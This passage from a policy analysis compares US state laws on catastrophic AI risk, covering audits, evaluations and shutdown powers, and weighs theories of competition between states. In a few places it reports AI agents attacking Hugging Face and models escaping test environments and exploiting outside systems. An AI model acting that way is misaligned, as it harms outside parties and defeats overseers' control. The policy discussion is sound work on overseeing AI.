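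Together, the two intervals can require more evaluations than risk reports. A developer must hire an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report. If it publishes reports on day 0 and day 180, the evaluations that follow will be at least 150 days apart, which is longer than the law allows, so it needs another one in between. A developer on this schedule would need about four evaluations a year, while one that published a risk report every 120 days would need only three.

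The evaluators would do what Wisor had asked for, except that they could not stop a release:

- They would assess each type of catastrophic risk from the developer's models, with access to its most capable ones.
- They would assess how far the models can automate AI research, and whether this makes the risks greater or harder to monitor.
- They would review the developer's latest risk report and state whether they disagreed with any of its claims.
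- They would publish their own findings within 30 days of delivering them to the developer, with limited redactions.

According to Ryan, the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. A developer could therefore keep selling its model after a damning evaluation, though customers, insurers and courts could also read the evaluation.

The amendment also addresses the conflict of interest created by having developers choose and pay the evaluators of their own models. Evaluators would have to certify their independence to the attorney general and disclose their funding. The attorney general would set standards for their qualifications, look into licensing them, and provide or arrange other funding if the legislature supplied money. Developers would pay evaluators at market rates until another source of funding existed.

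The timetable looks less well thought out. Audits and evaluations would begin on 1 January 2027 for companies that already count as large frontier developers, but the attorney general would have a year after the act took effect to produce the plan for deciding who qualifies as an evaluator. The first evaluators could start work before that plan existed. TechNet's complaint about missing standards is stronger here than in Illinois, because the evaluators would have to judge how dangerous a model is.

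Anthropic, Encode and Secure AI Project support the Senate language, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. In mid-November a State House reporter told NEPM that the public knew little about the state of talks on any bill in conference. Under new legislative rules, 31 July was the deadline for sending bills to conference, not for finishing talks, so negotiators can continue into January. Katzen (2026), in *Beacon Hill Roll Call*, reported on 4 December that neither chamber had held a recorded vote in the week of 23 to 27 November. At the start of December, the testing requirement had one chamber's support but was not law. If the committee accepts it, the 1 January start date will probably have to change.

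### California after SB 53: two laws and a set of recommendations

California passed two laws on AI auditing in 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. Senator McNerney's SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems for safety. Moses explains that if someone later sues over harm from the system, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, so a good audit would help the developer in court. The criteria for approving these organisations are due by 1 May 2027.

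California's AB 1405, from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, regulates AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems must join a state registry and meet standards for independence and reporting. California is setting these rules before it requires anyone to be audited, whereas Illinois started by requiring audits. If both states keep to their timetables, Illinois audits will begin a year before California's registry opens.

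On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which told state agencies to speed up both laws and to recommend further measures. The agencies had to consider mandatory outside verification, auditors embedded in companies, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. The Government Operations Agency published its report on 18 November after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main recommendations:

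- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent experts should test models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models.
- The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

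These recommendations do not yet change what any developer must do, despite the title of the governor's announcement. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. Legislators could make it take effect sooner with a two-thirds vote. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign it.

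If California adopted the recommendations, its rules would in some ways be stricter than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models, while the recommendations would let the state order them to do so. The recommendations would also have the state set safety standards, replacing the central principle of SB 53 that each company chooses its own safety measures.

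### Michigan, Connecticut and the bills that failed

Enacted laws are easier to find than failed bills, so a history based on them can make progress look steadier than it was. MultiState counted about a dozen bills on catastrophic risk in 2025, and only two of them became law that year.

Michigan's HB 4668 follows a different template. According to CSIS, the bill would cover developers whose spending on computing exceeded $5 million for one model and $100 million for all their models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the low figure for a single model was meant to catch efficient models such as DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost its Chinese developer about $6 million to train. The 10^26 threshold in the enacted laws would miss such a model. The bill would also require outside audits, but it would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. An earlier Illinois bill, HB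 3506, used the same two spending tests, so this template also spread between states. Neither state has enacted its bill, and CSIS describes Michigan's as far from final approval.

Connecticut enacted a much narrower law. It covers internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers, according to Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. It therefore covers only one part of California's law and omits the public safety framework on which the rest depends.

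Utah's HB 286 was closer to the Illinois bills. It used the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test. Like Anthropic's preferred bill in Illinois, it combined a public safety plan with a child protection plan. Large developers would have had 15 days to report safety incidents, and whistleblowers could have sued. A House committee approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

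Proposals to increase or reduce AI developers' liability have also made little progress. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to make developers more liable for harm. None of the three enacted laws does this, and Illinois did not adopt OpenAI's liability shield.

CSIS compared six state bills with three other sets of rules or commitments, up to June 2026, and found that the most demanding proposals failed while moderate ones became law. The bills that passed mostly reflected existing industry practice. SB 1047 is the clearest example of a demanding bill that failed, and CSIS found that no newer bill in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

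The finding holds for the most demanding bills, but modest bills can fail too. Massachusetts's S. 2630, which CSIS places among the lightest, has not passed. Utah's bill was broadly similar to SB 53 and failed because of federal opposition. SB 3444 would have been gentler on developers than any of the enacted laws, but Illinois passed a stricter bill instead. What counts as moderate can also change quickly. CSIS had described mandatory outside evaluation as fragile after California and New York both removed it, but Illinois later included an audit requirement.

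More states may soon pass such laws. Democratic governors signed all three enacted so far, and in November 2026 Democrats won full control of six more state governments (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Interest is not limited to Democrats, though, since a Republican sponsored Utah's bill.

### Which texts were stricter, and why

The table compares each text with an earlier one, named in brackets. "Liability" means a developer's legal responsibility to pay for harm, and doesn't include penalties for breaking the act's own rules.

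| Text and status | Coverage | Audits | Incident reporting | Penalties | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, law (SB 1047 as passed) | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, law (SB 53) | Equal, apart from small exemptions | Equal: none | Stricter | Stricter | Equal |
| Illinois SB 3444, not enacted (SB 53) | Not comparable | Equal: none required | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
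| Illinois SB 315, law (amended RAISE Act) | Equal | Stricter | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Massachusetts Senate text, in conference (SB 315) | Probably equal | Stricter | Probably weaker: 15 days in related drafts | Similar: attorney general can sue | Probably equal |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, law (SB 53) | Equal | Equal for developers, stricter for auditors | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| California recommendations, not law (SB 53) | Stricter | Stricter | Stricter | None announced | None announced |

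The table uses the 72-hour reporting deadline in Illinois's enacted statute rather than the 15 days CSIS lists. It omits whistleblower protection, which is weaker in New York's act than in California's.

Standards fell sharply from the vetoed SB 1047 to the enacted SB 53, then rose modestly in the New York and Illinois laws. No later bill restored SB 1047's liability provisions. The rises had different causes, and it is hard to attribute any of them to a state trying to outdo another.

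New York kept its stricter deadline from an earlier version of its bill, which was older than California's law. The higher penalty for repeat violations probably comes from that version too, because the final act keeps its three-to-one ratio between the penalties for later and first violations.

Illinois copied New York's deadline and penalties exactly. Persistent advocacy better explains its audit, since Secure AI Project had wanted one in California and Didech had put one in his own bill. Legislators could also point to recent events. Didech mentioned a mass shooting inspired by AI, an attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous to release publicly because it could be used as a cyberweapon. The sponsors also boasted of being first, so they evidently saw some credit in going beyond other states. But they said this after the bill had passed,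 and it does not show that competition led them to add the audit.

In Massachusetts, Cusack's House amendment, with evaluations every 180 days, dates from no later than the week of 6 to 10 July. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 to 13 July, according to the company's own incident report, so the attack cannot have inspired the idea, though it may have helped it succeed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the day the Senate committee released a draft that proposed only a commission, and a week later senators voted for testing every 120 days. The timing is suggestive, but the senators' published statements about the bill do not mention the attack. Imitation explains much of the rest, because the compliance audit closely follows the Illinois one, including its rules on taking notes and copies.

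Massachusetts was also competing for AI business. The Senate bill included $75 million for developing and applying AI, and Ryan reports that state leaders wanted to stop start-up talent from leaving. If competition for companies simply drove standards down, senators would have had good reason to leave out the testing requirement. They may have thought it would drive few companies away, since it depends on what a developer does and not on where its offices are.

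New incidents best explain California's November recommendations. The governor's office cited dozens of cases in which AI models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems, and Nick Maduros, the head of the agency that wrote the report, said that "recent events" had made more oversight urgent. Newsom compared California favourably with the federal government rather than with other states, criticising the Trump administration for leaving AI companies to regulate themselves.

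According to CSIS, the texts are also similar because the same people and organisations worked on many of them. State legislators coordinated their bills, the same advocacy groups and companies took part in several states, and some of those groups had the same donors. An advocate who loses a clause in one state can propose it again in the next, as Secure AI Project did with the audit clause. Standards can rise this way without competition between states, but can stall if the advocates lose interest or the companies withdraw their support.

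## Why competition between states could raise or lower standards

Economists and lawyers were debating competition between governments long before anyone proposed laws on catastrophic AI risk. They have studied towns that compete for residents and states that compete for company registrations and factories. In this literature, a race to the top usually ends in laws that suit the people they affect, which may not be the strictest laws. Whether competition produces such laws depends mostly on who can escape a law by going elsewhere and who suffers if the law is weak.

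### Towns that compete for residents

In the 1950s economists doubted that any market could show how much people wanted public goods such as police protection. People can enjoy these goods even if they pay little tax, so they have a reason to understate how much they value them. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, answered that people reveal which local services they want when they choose where to live. A family with children might move to a suburb that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer might pick a town with a municipal course. If there are enough towns, nearly everyone can find a suitable mix of taxes and services.

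Tiebout's model assumes that residents move freely, know what every town offers and do not depend on a local job. It also assumes that no town's services help or harm people in other towns. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, showed that a rigorous version of the model needs assumptions so special that local public goods become essentially private ones. When he relaxed those assumptions, the model might have no stable outcome, or it might have one in which some people could be made better off without making anyone worse off.

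Laws on catastrophic AI risk fit Tiebout's model badly. He thought it applied "with less force" to states than to towns, and few people would move to Illinois because it audits AI developers. The benefits also cross state lines. If an Illinois audit leads a developer to repair a safeguard against biological weapons, people in Ohio are safer too. Tiebout recognised this problem and noted that a town gains when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease. He thought governments might need to combine where such spillovers were large, and gave the FBI's role in law enforcement as an example.

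### States that compete to register companies

An American company can register in any state, regardless of where it does business, and that state's law governs the relationship between its managers and shareholders. In 1974 William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that this freedom had made company law worse. Loewenstein (2000) sets out his case in *Delaware as Demon*. In January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange were registered in Delaware, and company registrations and related services brought in about a quarter of the state's revenue. Managers decide where to register, so Delaware had a reason to write laws that favoured managers over shareholders, and rival states had to match them. Cary saw this as a race to the bottom and wanted Congress to set minimum protections for shareholders.

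Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked investors. If a state's law lets managers enrich themselves, investors will pay less for shares in companies registered there. Those companies then pay more than their competitors to raise money, so their profits and share prices fall. A buyer can take one over cheaply, move its registration to a better state and replace the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore register in states whose laws investors like, and states that want registrations should pass such laws.

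If Cary were right, a company's shares should fall when it announces a move of its registration, since the managers would be moving for their own benefit. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano 2014) counts eight studies of such announcements. All eight found that shares rose by more than the wider market would predict, on average by 1.28 percent, although the strength of the result varied. Other researchers used the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Daines found that this ratio was 5 percent higher for Delaware companies. Subramanian, using a later period, found a gap of 2.8 percent that had faded by the end of the 1990s. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the announcements, because good companies may choose Delaware for reasons unrelated to its law.

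Takeover law is the main problem for Winter's side. More than forty states have made hostile takeovers harder, often at the request of a local company that feared one. These laws protect the managers whom Winter expected takeovers to discipline. Romano, who defends state competition, replies that Delaware acted late and more mildly than other states. When Pennsylvania passed an especially harsh law, investors pressed companies to opt out, and most of the state's publicly traded companies did.

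Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, calls the evidence on whether states race to the top or to the bottom "almost necessarily inconclusive". Moderates on both sides accept that managers sometimes choose a law that harms shareholders, and disagree only about how often and how much. LoPucki, in *Corporate Charter Competition*, rejects both labels and argues that competition for corporate charters can produce only deregulation.

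Even if Winter were clearly right about company law, that would tell us little about AI safety. A company can adopt Delaware's company law by filing papers, but an AI developer that sells to Californians cannot escape California's AI law by choosing Delaware's. Winter's argument also depends on the people who would suffer from a bad law having some influence over the company. Shareholders have it because they can refuse to buy its shares. Romano therefore cites the lack of significant effects on outsiders as a reason to leave company law to the states.

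Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be people outside the company that caused it. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion takes a risk that could cause $500 billion of damage. Its shareholders can lose at most their $50 billion, so even well-informed investors have no financial reason to consider the other $450 billion. They might also prefer a state that let the developer take the risk. Insurance and liability law could correct some of this, but none of the three enacted laws increases developers' liability for harm their models cause.

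### States that compete for factories

Environmental law is a closer comparison, because pollution harms people who have no stake in the company. In *Environmental Protection & the States*, Graham (1998) recalls that a powerful argument for national laws in the early 1970s was the belief that states neglected pollution control to attract business. A fire on Cleveland's Cuyahoga River and an oil spill off Santa Barbara, both in 1969, had become symbols of a race to the bottom.

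Richard Revesz challenged that argument in 1992. He restates his reasoning and answers his critics in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997). He argues that states competing for industry are selling the right to locate within their borders, and that competition between sellers is usually good. He relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which new investment raises wages but pollutes the air. If a tighter pollution rule would give residents cleaner air worth $10 million to them and cost them $7 million in wages, the state should adopt it. If tightening the rule further would bring benefits of $6 million and cost $8 million, the state should stop. Under the model's assumptions, states that compete this way choose the best standard for society.

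Revesz accepts that a company powerful enough to affect prices can pressure a state into setting a standard that is too lax, and that a state with market power can impose one that is too strict. He also thinks that a national pollution rule would not end the competition, because states would offer companies lower taxes or weaker rules in other areas.

His largest exception is for harm that crosses state lines, which he considers a compelling reason for federal rules. But badly designed federal rules can make this harm worse. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited pollution in the air near the ground, which gave states a reason to encourage tall chimneys that sent the pollution to their neighbours. The country had two chimneys above 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

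The evidence does not favour a general race to the bottom. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that air quality was already improving rapidly before the federal government took over regulation in 1970. Cleaner air doesn't prove that states had chosen the right standards, since changes in fuel and industry also affect pollution. Teske, a scholar of public affairs who had reviewed more than 40 studies of state regulation, concluded in 2004 that state environmental policies had generally not led to such a race. But Engel, a law professor, had argued in 1997 that there was also little empirical support for the claim that competition is beneficial.

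AI developers resemble Revesz's powerful companies in some ways. There are only a few of them, they employ highly paid people, and a governor would not want to lose one. But while a factory can escape a state's pollution rules by moving to another state, a developer that moves its offices and keeps its customers in the original state may still have to follow the law. Competition over where companies locate should therefore weaken AI safety rules less than it weakens, for example, taxes on data centres. Revesz's point about substitutes also helps to explain Massachusetts, where senators could vote for model testing and offer the industry money in the same bill.

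Catastrophic AI harm fits his exception closely. His example is an endangered species that lives in one state, where local people pay most of the cost of protecting it and the whole country benefits. A state that restrains its own AI developers is in much the same position.

### A company's choice between complying, splitting and leaving

One state's law can also change what companies do elsewhere, even if no other state acts. California's rules on car emissions are the standard example. California was by far the carmakers' largest market in the United States, and building different cars for different states is expensive, so Teske thought carmakers might sell cars that met California's standards in every state. In 1995, the political scientist David Vogel called this kind of upward pull the California effect.

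Anu Bradford, a law professor, made a similar argument about the European Union. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler 2025) describes her "Brussels Effect" as a mix of governments copying European rules and companies following them outside Europe. Bradford's theory requires a large market, a regulator able and willing to enforce strict rules, customers who cannot easily move out of its reach, and a product that is expensive to split into separate versions.

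A simple model shows how these conditions work together. Let *p* be the company's profit in the strict state before compliance costs. Let *s* be the cost of complying only in that state, including the cost of keeping a separate version. Let *n* be the cost of complying everywhere, including any sales lost elsewhere. The company leaves the strict state if both *s* and *n* are greater than *p*. Otherwise it complies in whichever way is cheaper. The cases below are invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

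| *p* | *s* | *n* | What the company does | Profit left from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90 | 30 | Complies everywhere | 370 |
| 400 | 90 | 500 | Makes a separate version | 310 |
| 400 | 450 | 500 | Leaves the state | 0 |

Complying everywhere can cost a company less than complying in one state when the rule is cheap to follow and selling separate versions is expensive. A carmaker, for example, would need a second production line. The state's law then changes the company's conduct across the country. In the middle row, people in other states gain nothing from the law because the company sells them the old version.

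A legislature that expects the company to leave may weaken its rule until staying is profitable again. But only the company knows *p*, *s* and *n* accurately, and it has a reason to exaggerate its costs. Legislators can therefore weaken a rule in response to a threat that the company would never have carried out. The warnings about SB 1047 were never tested and may have been threats of this kind.

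States that copy each other's text can enforce a stricter rule together than either could alone. Suppose a second state, where the company makes $300 million in profit, adopts the same rule as the state in the last row, and one special version satisfies both. That version still costs $450 million but now protects $700 million of profit, so the company stays. If the two rules conflicted and each state needed its own $450 million version, the company would leave both. States that write incompatible rules therefore lose some of that power. A stricter addition such as the Illinois audit does not create such a conflict, because a company can pass an audit in Illinois without breaking any rule in California.

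Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. He compares this with global companies that applied the European Union's data protection rules worldwide to avoid running separate systems. He made this forecast two weeks after the Illinois law was signed, and the comparison fits some duties better than others.

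### Why a company cannot easily confine a training duty to one state

A developer usually trains one large model and then offers it to customers everywhere, so a state's rule about training affects the model that all of them use. If California required developers to monitor every training run for attempts to break into other companies' systems, a developer could not limit the monitoring to California, because a training run isn't divided by state.

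The developer would have to train a second model to confine the duty to one state. Suppose the second model costs $300 million and the monitoring costs $30 million. Complying everywhere then costs $30 million and complying in only one state costs $330 million, so the developer has no reason to train a second model. Even if the monitoring cost $250 million, complying everywhere would still be $300 million cheaper. But if the duty cost $450 million and the state was worth only $400 million in profit, the developer would prefer to leave the state. Whether leaving would free it from the duty depends on whether the law covers companies that sell in the state, train there or merely have offices there.

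Security is also hard to confine to one state, because a thief who copies the weights from a poorly guarded computer in Texas gets the same model that Californians use. A published safety framework is even harder to confine, because anyone in the country can read it.

Other duties are much easier to meet in one state alone. A developer can add a warning, an age check or a filter only for users who appear to be in that state. It can sometimes give those users a version of the model with some extra training, which costs far less than a new model. It can also obey a ban on releasing a dangerous model by withholding the model from that state and selling it everywhere else. The release ban in the original RAISE Act, though stricter than the disclosure duties that replaced it, might therefore have spread less readily.

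For duties on training and security, frontier AI meets most of Bradford's conditions for a state's rules to spread nationally. California is a large market, and its users will not move to avoid a safety law. It is less clear that California meets the enforcement condition, because its enforcement staff is small and it relies on companies' own plans. If a state's rules do spread nationally, any weaknesses in them will spread too.

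### A legislature's choice between acting and relying on others

A state legislature that weighs only its own residents' gains and losses may reject a law that would benefit the country as a whole. Suppose a law produces safety benefits worth 100 units across the country, but the state that passes it loses 5 units. If the state's residents receive 2 percent of the benefit, they gain 2 units and lose 5, so the state does not pass the law. If they receive 12 percent, they gain 12 units and the state passes it. The state comes out ahead only if its residents receive more than 5 percent. In a country of fifty states that each receive 2 percent, no state would pass the law, although the country would be 95 units better off if one did.

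This is a reason to expect large states to lead. California has roughly 12 percent of the US population, New York 6 percent, Illinois 4 percent and Massachusetts 2 percent. Once California passes a law, people in a small state receive their 2 units of benefit even if their own state does nothing. A copy of the law would also add less than the original did, because the developers already comply. If the copy added only 10 units nationwide, even a state with 12 percent of the benefit would gain 1.2 units, well below the cost of 5. The model therefore predicts one or two leaders and many states that rely on them.

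Most states have passed nothing on catastrophic risk. But Illinois passed a stricter law than California's, and the Massachusetts Senate voted for an even stricter one. If the model is right about benefits, acting must cost these states much less than 5 units.

There are good reasons to think that competition between states raises standards. A legislature that copies another state's text saves most of the drafting work. More importantly, most of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, so an audit required by Illinois costs people in Illinois very little. Romano describes the general problem that states provide too much of something when outsiders pay for it and too little when outsiders share the benefit. Both effects apply to AI safety laws. Suppose a law yields 100 units of safety but costs 150, of which Illinois bears only 1. Illinois would gain 4 units and pass the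 law even though the country as a whole would lose 50, so a rise in standards could be a mistake.

California has the opposite problem. If hosting the industry raised its cost from 5 units to 15, that cost would exceed its 12 units of benefit. This is one possible explanation for why Newsom worried in 2024 about losing the state's lead in AI, while Illinois legislators later found it easy to vote for an audit.

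Legislators also care about votes, which the model doesn't include. People hear companies complain about a law but can't see the disasters it prevents. Revesz notes that many citizens with a little at stake each tend to lose to a few companies with a lot at stake, though he adds that this can happen in Congress as easily as in a state. Public concern about AI may have weakened the companies' advantage by autumn 2026.

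### Four reasons why standards might rise

If several states adopt stricter laws one after another, competition is only one possible explanation. Each of the causes below would leave different evidence.

| Cause | How it raises standards | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for approval | Politicians try to do better than those in other states | Before the vote, they say they want to beat a particular state |
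| Imitation | Legislators borrow a text that already exists | Shared wording, including shared mistakes |
| Market reach | Companies apply one state's rule everywhere | Conduct changes in states that have no such law |
| Shared response to events | The same incident alarms several legislatures | States act at about the same time, even if they are not rivals |

States can compete for voters' approval even if no one moves. Tiebout observed in a footnote that city managers face pressure to keep taxes down partly because rival cities' costs are public and easy to compare. Voters could compare safety laws the same way, though probably few know what their own state requires. Politicians' ambition may be a stronger motive. Teske found that many state attorneys general pursued national companies to build a reputation before running for higher office, and several sponsors of AI bills ran for Congress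 in 2026. Such politicians may care more about impressing their own voters and donors than about beating another state.

Imitation best describes the AI laws, since New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California. It is common in technology law. California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, and at least nineteen states had adopted one by February 2025, according to Kohler. Magnuson points out that each state learns from other states' laws when making its choice, and other states then learn from that choice. But imitation can also lower a standard, as New York's experience shows.

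Market reach affects companies directly, and any effect on other states' laws is indirect. A company that already follows California's rules everywhere loses little if Illinois enacts them too, so it has less reason to fight the bill. It should object mainly to whatever the bill adds. TechNet's complaint in Illinois fits this pattern, since it was about the audit. Market reach can also discourage new laws, because a legislature may see no point in requiring what companies already do.

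States responding to the same events can look as if they are competing. In the mid-1980s it became difficult and expensive to insure company directors against lawsuits, and a 1985 Delaware court decision made directors more anxious about being sued. Romano reports that by 1987, thirty-five states had reduced directors' exposure to shareholder lawsuits. Indiana, Delaware and Virginia first tried three different approaches, and most other states then copied Delaware's. So many states acted at once because of the insurance crisis, but competition also played a part. According to the legislative histories in several states, the law was meant to stop local companies from re-registering in Delaware.

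Romano calls this defensive competition, in which states try to keep the companies they have rather than displace Delaware. Loewenstein is more sceptical that states compete much. He thinks scholars overlook a simpler motive, that legislators often pass what they believe is good policy. In *Delaware's Competition* (2003), Roe argues that the strongest pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, which can take over an issue if the state handles it badly. Each explanation could apply to AI laws, and more than one could be true of the same bill.

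There is clearer evidence that imitation and alarming incidents shaped state AI laws than that rivalry between states did. If a committee wrote in its report that Illinois needed an audit requirement to overtake New York, that would be good evidence of rivalry.

Whether standards keep rising depends on what drives them. Imitation and market reach can carry a standard to other states or other customers, but neither gives a legislature a reason to go beyond the strictest law already in force. Incidents can provide that reason, although the pressure may fade when the news coverage does. Competition for voters' approval could keep standards rising without a new incident if voters reward the politician who goes further. The same competition could equally lower standards if voters began to blame strict laws for lost jobs.

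## Whether each state should go further or match the last

People who follow these laws disagree about whether standards should keep rising from state to state. Anthropic wants each new state law to be stricter than the last, while OpenAI wants states to pass nearly identical laws. Some safety advocates fear that if the first law is mild, no American government will require more. Free-market critics want Congress to override most state rules on AI.

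### Anthropic's case for stricter laws

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2025 that a uniform federal approach was better than a patchwork of state laws. But he said AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, so the company had supported SB 53 (Amodei's statement on American AI leadership). By July 2026 the company thought the first state laws might already be out of date. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful AI systems.

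Anthropic (2026) had set out what it wanted a month earlier in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework includes several things that none of the three enacted laws contains:

- Developers would publish a report on the risks of their models at least every six months.
- An outside evaluator would examine the models, review the latest risk report and publish any disagreement with it.
- Theft of model weights would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt.
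- The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.
- The government would have some way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk.

The framework does not settle what power an agency should have to block models. An agency might fine a developer, forbid it to release more models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict access to a model already on sale. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to ask a court to order each of these measures. The framework is less strict on incident reporting than some existing laws. It gives developers 15 days to report, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the federal government and advises states to adapt it to their own capacity.

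The Massachusetts Senate's rules on evaluators closely resemble those in Anthropic's framework, including the review of risk reports and the certificate of independence. The Senate adopted its text about six weeks after Anthropic published the framework, so the drafters probably drew on it. According to PYMNTS, Fernandez wrote that the Senate's version "raises the bar on AI safety".

Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) describes an October letter to Newsom in which Anthropic asked California to regulate AI further. The company proposed that evaluators report dangers to the attorney general. If the attorney general found an imminent risk of catastrophic harm, a court could suspend the model. Developers would pay into a state-run fund instead of hiring evaluators directly, and the state could assign evaluators by lottery. Anthropic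 said California could become an example for other states.

Few people can do this work yet. Anthropic itself concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". An evaluator who missed a danger could falsely reassure the public. Anthropic proposes to begin anyway, while governments set standards for evaluators, rate them and help to fund new ones. This is a good answer as long as evaluators only publish opinions, but a weaker one once a court relies on an opinion to suspend a model, because a mistake in either direction then does much more harm.

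Others doubt the company's motives. Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) reports that White House AI czar David Sacks accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry or company bends regulation to its own advantage. Anthropic does have a commercial interest here. It already works with evaluators who have access inside the company, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has none. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public when it released the framework, and investors may like a company that regulators trust.

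But some of Anthropic's proposals go well beyond its own practice. On 30 November Amodei suggested that federal law make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable model to help build later ones. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

Some safety advocates complain that Anthropic asks too little of Congress. In autumn 2026 it circulated a draft federal bill. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the draft as weaker on enforcement than the leading House bill and harsher on state laws. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that any override of state law should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model (thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand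 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The draft might have overridden some of the rules that Anthropic was itself urging states to pass. Amodei's November proposal would let states exceed the federal minimum.

### OpenAI's reverse federalism

OpenAI has changed its mind about state laws but has consistently wanted uniform rules. In March 2025 it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would spare companies "overly burdensome state laws", as Fortune (2025) reported. That August OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to bring state rules into line with national and global ones. By July 2026 three states had acted, and OpenAI thought state laws could themselves produce uniform rules. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states can create a de facto national standard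 by passing laws that "mirror one another".

He thinks these laws need three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He says further additions risk "policy creep", which would make the laws hard for regulators to enforce and take developers' resources away from safety. He also warns against "mission creep", in which states make national security decisions or carry out technical reviews that federal experts could do better.

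His colleague Donnie Fowler made the same argument against the Massachusetts proposal. In an interview with Ryan, Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the attacks legislators feared. But the Massachusetts Senate's text did not require an evaluation before each release or let evaluators block one, so the evaluations would delay a launch only if they took up staff needed for it.

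If every state copies the last one, the common text is unlikely to improve. Audits are one of Lehane's three elements only because Illinois departed from the text that California and New York had adopted. OpenAI replies that states can learn from experience. Its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, points out in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* that from 2029 Illinois officials must report every year on incidents and recommend updates to the law. But if Illinois adopted a recommended update and the other states did not, its law would no longer match theirs.

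In practice OpenAI has accepted some additions. In September it endorsed California's two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, and Forkast (2026) reports that Lehane presented this as reverse federalism. According to Infobae, OpenAI told Newsom in October that it supported shutdown controls and independent auditors inside companies, but it did not propose letting a government block a model. Neither was among the essentials Lehane had listed in July. So OpenAI seems to object to particular additions more than to additions in general.

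OpenAI also has a commercial interest in its position. It would save money if one set of documents satisfied every state, and it could release products sooner with fewer reviews. Still, duplicated paperwork is wasteful, and the claim that it takes time away from safety work could be true.

### The fear that a weak first law becomes the ceiling

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group known as ARI, examined SB 53 in November 2025 and called it "a good first step for transparency" but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". It found four things missing:

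- a systematic way to verify that companies keep their promises;
- a minimum standard for what they promise;
- an agency with the power to update the rules;
- any power to respond to an emergency.

ARI says SB 53 would not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model it was already selling. This is right unless the developer had promised to do so in its own safety framework.

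ARI worried less about these gaps in a state law than in a federal one. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could return to the subject, whereas Congress can take years to change a law even when most members agree it should. If Congress copied SB 53 and stopped states from going further, the gaps could remain nationwide for a long time.

A mild law can also hold back another state. A month after ARI praised the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed, Hochul secured an agreement to replace most of it with California's text.

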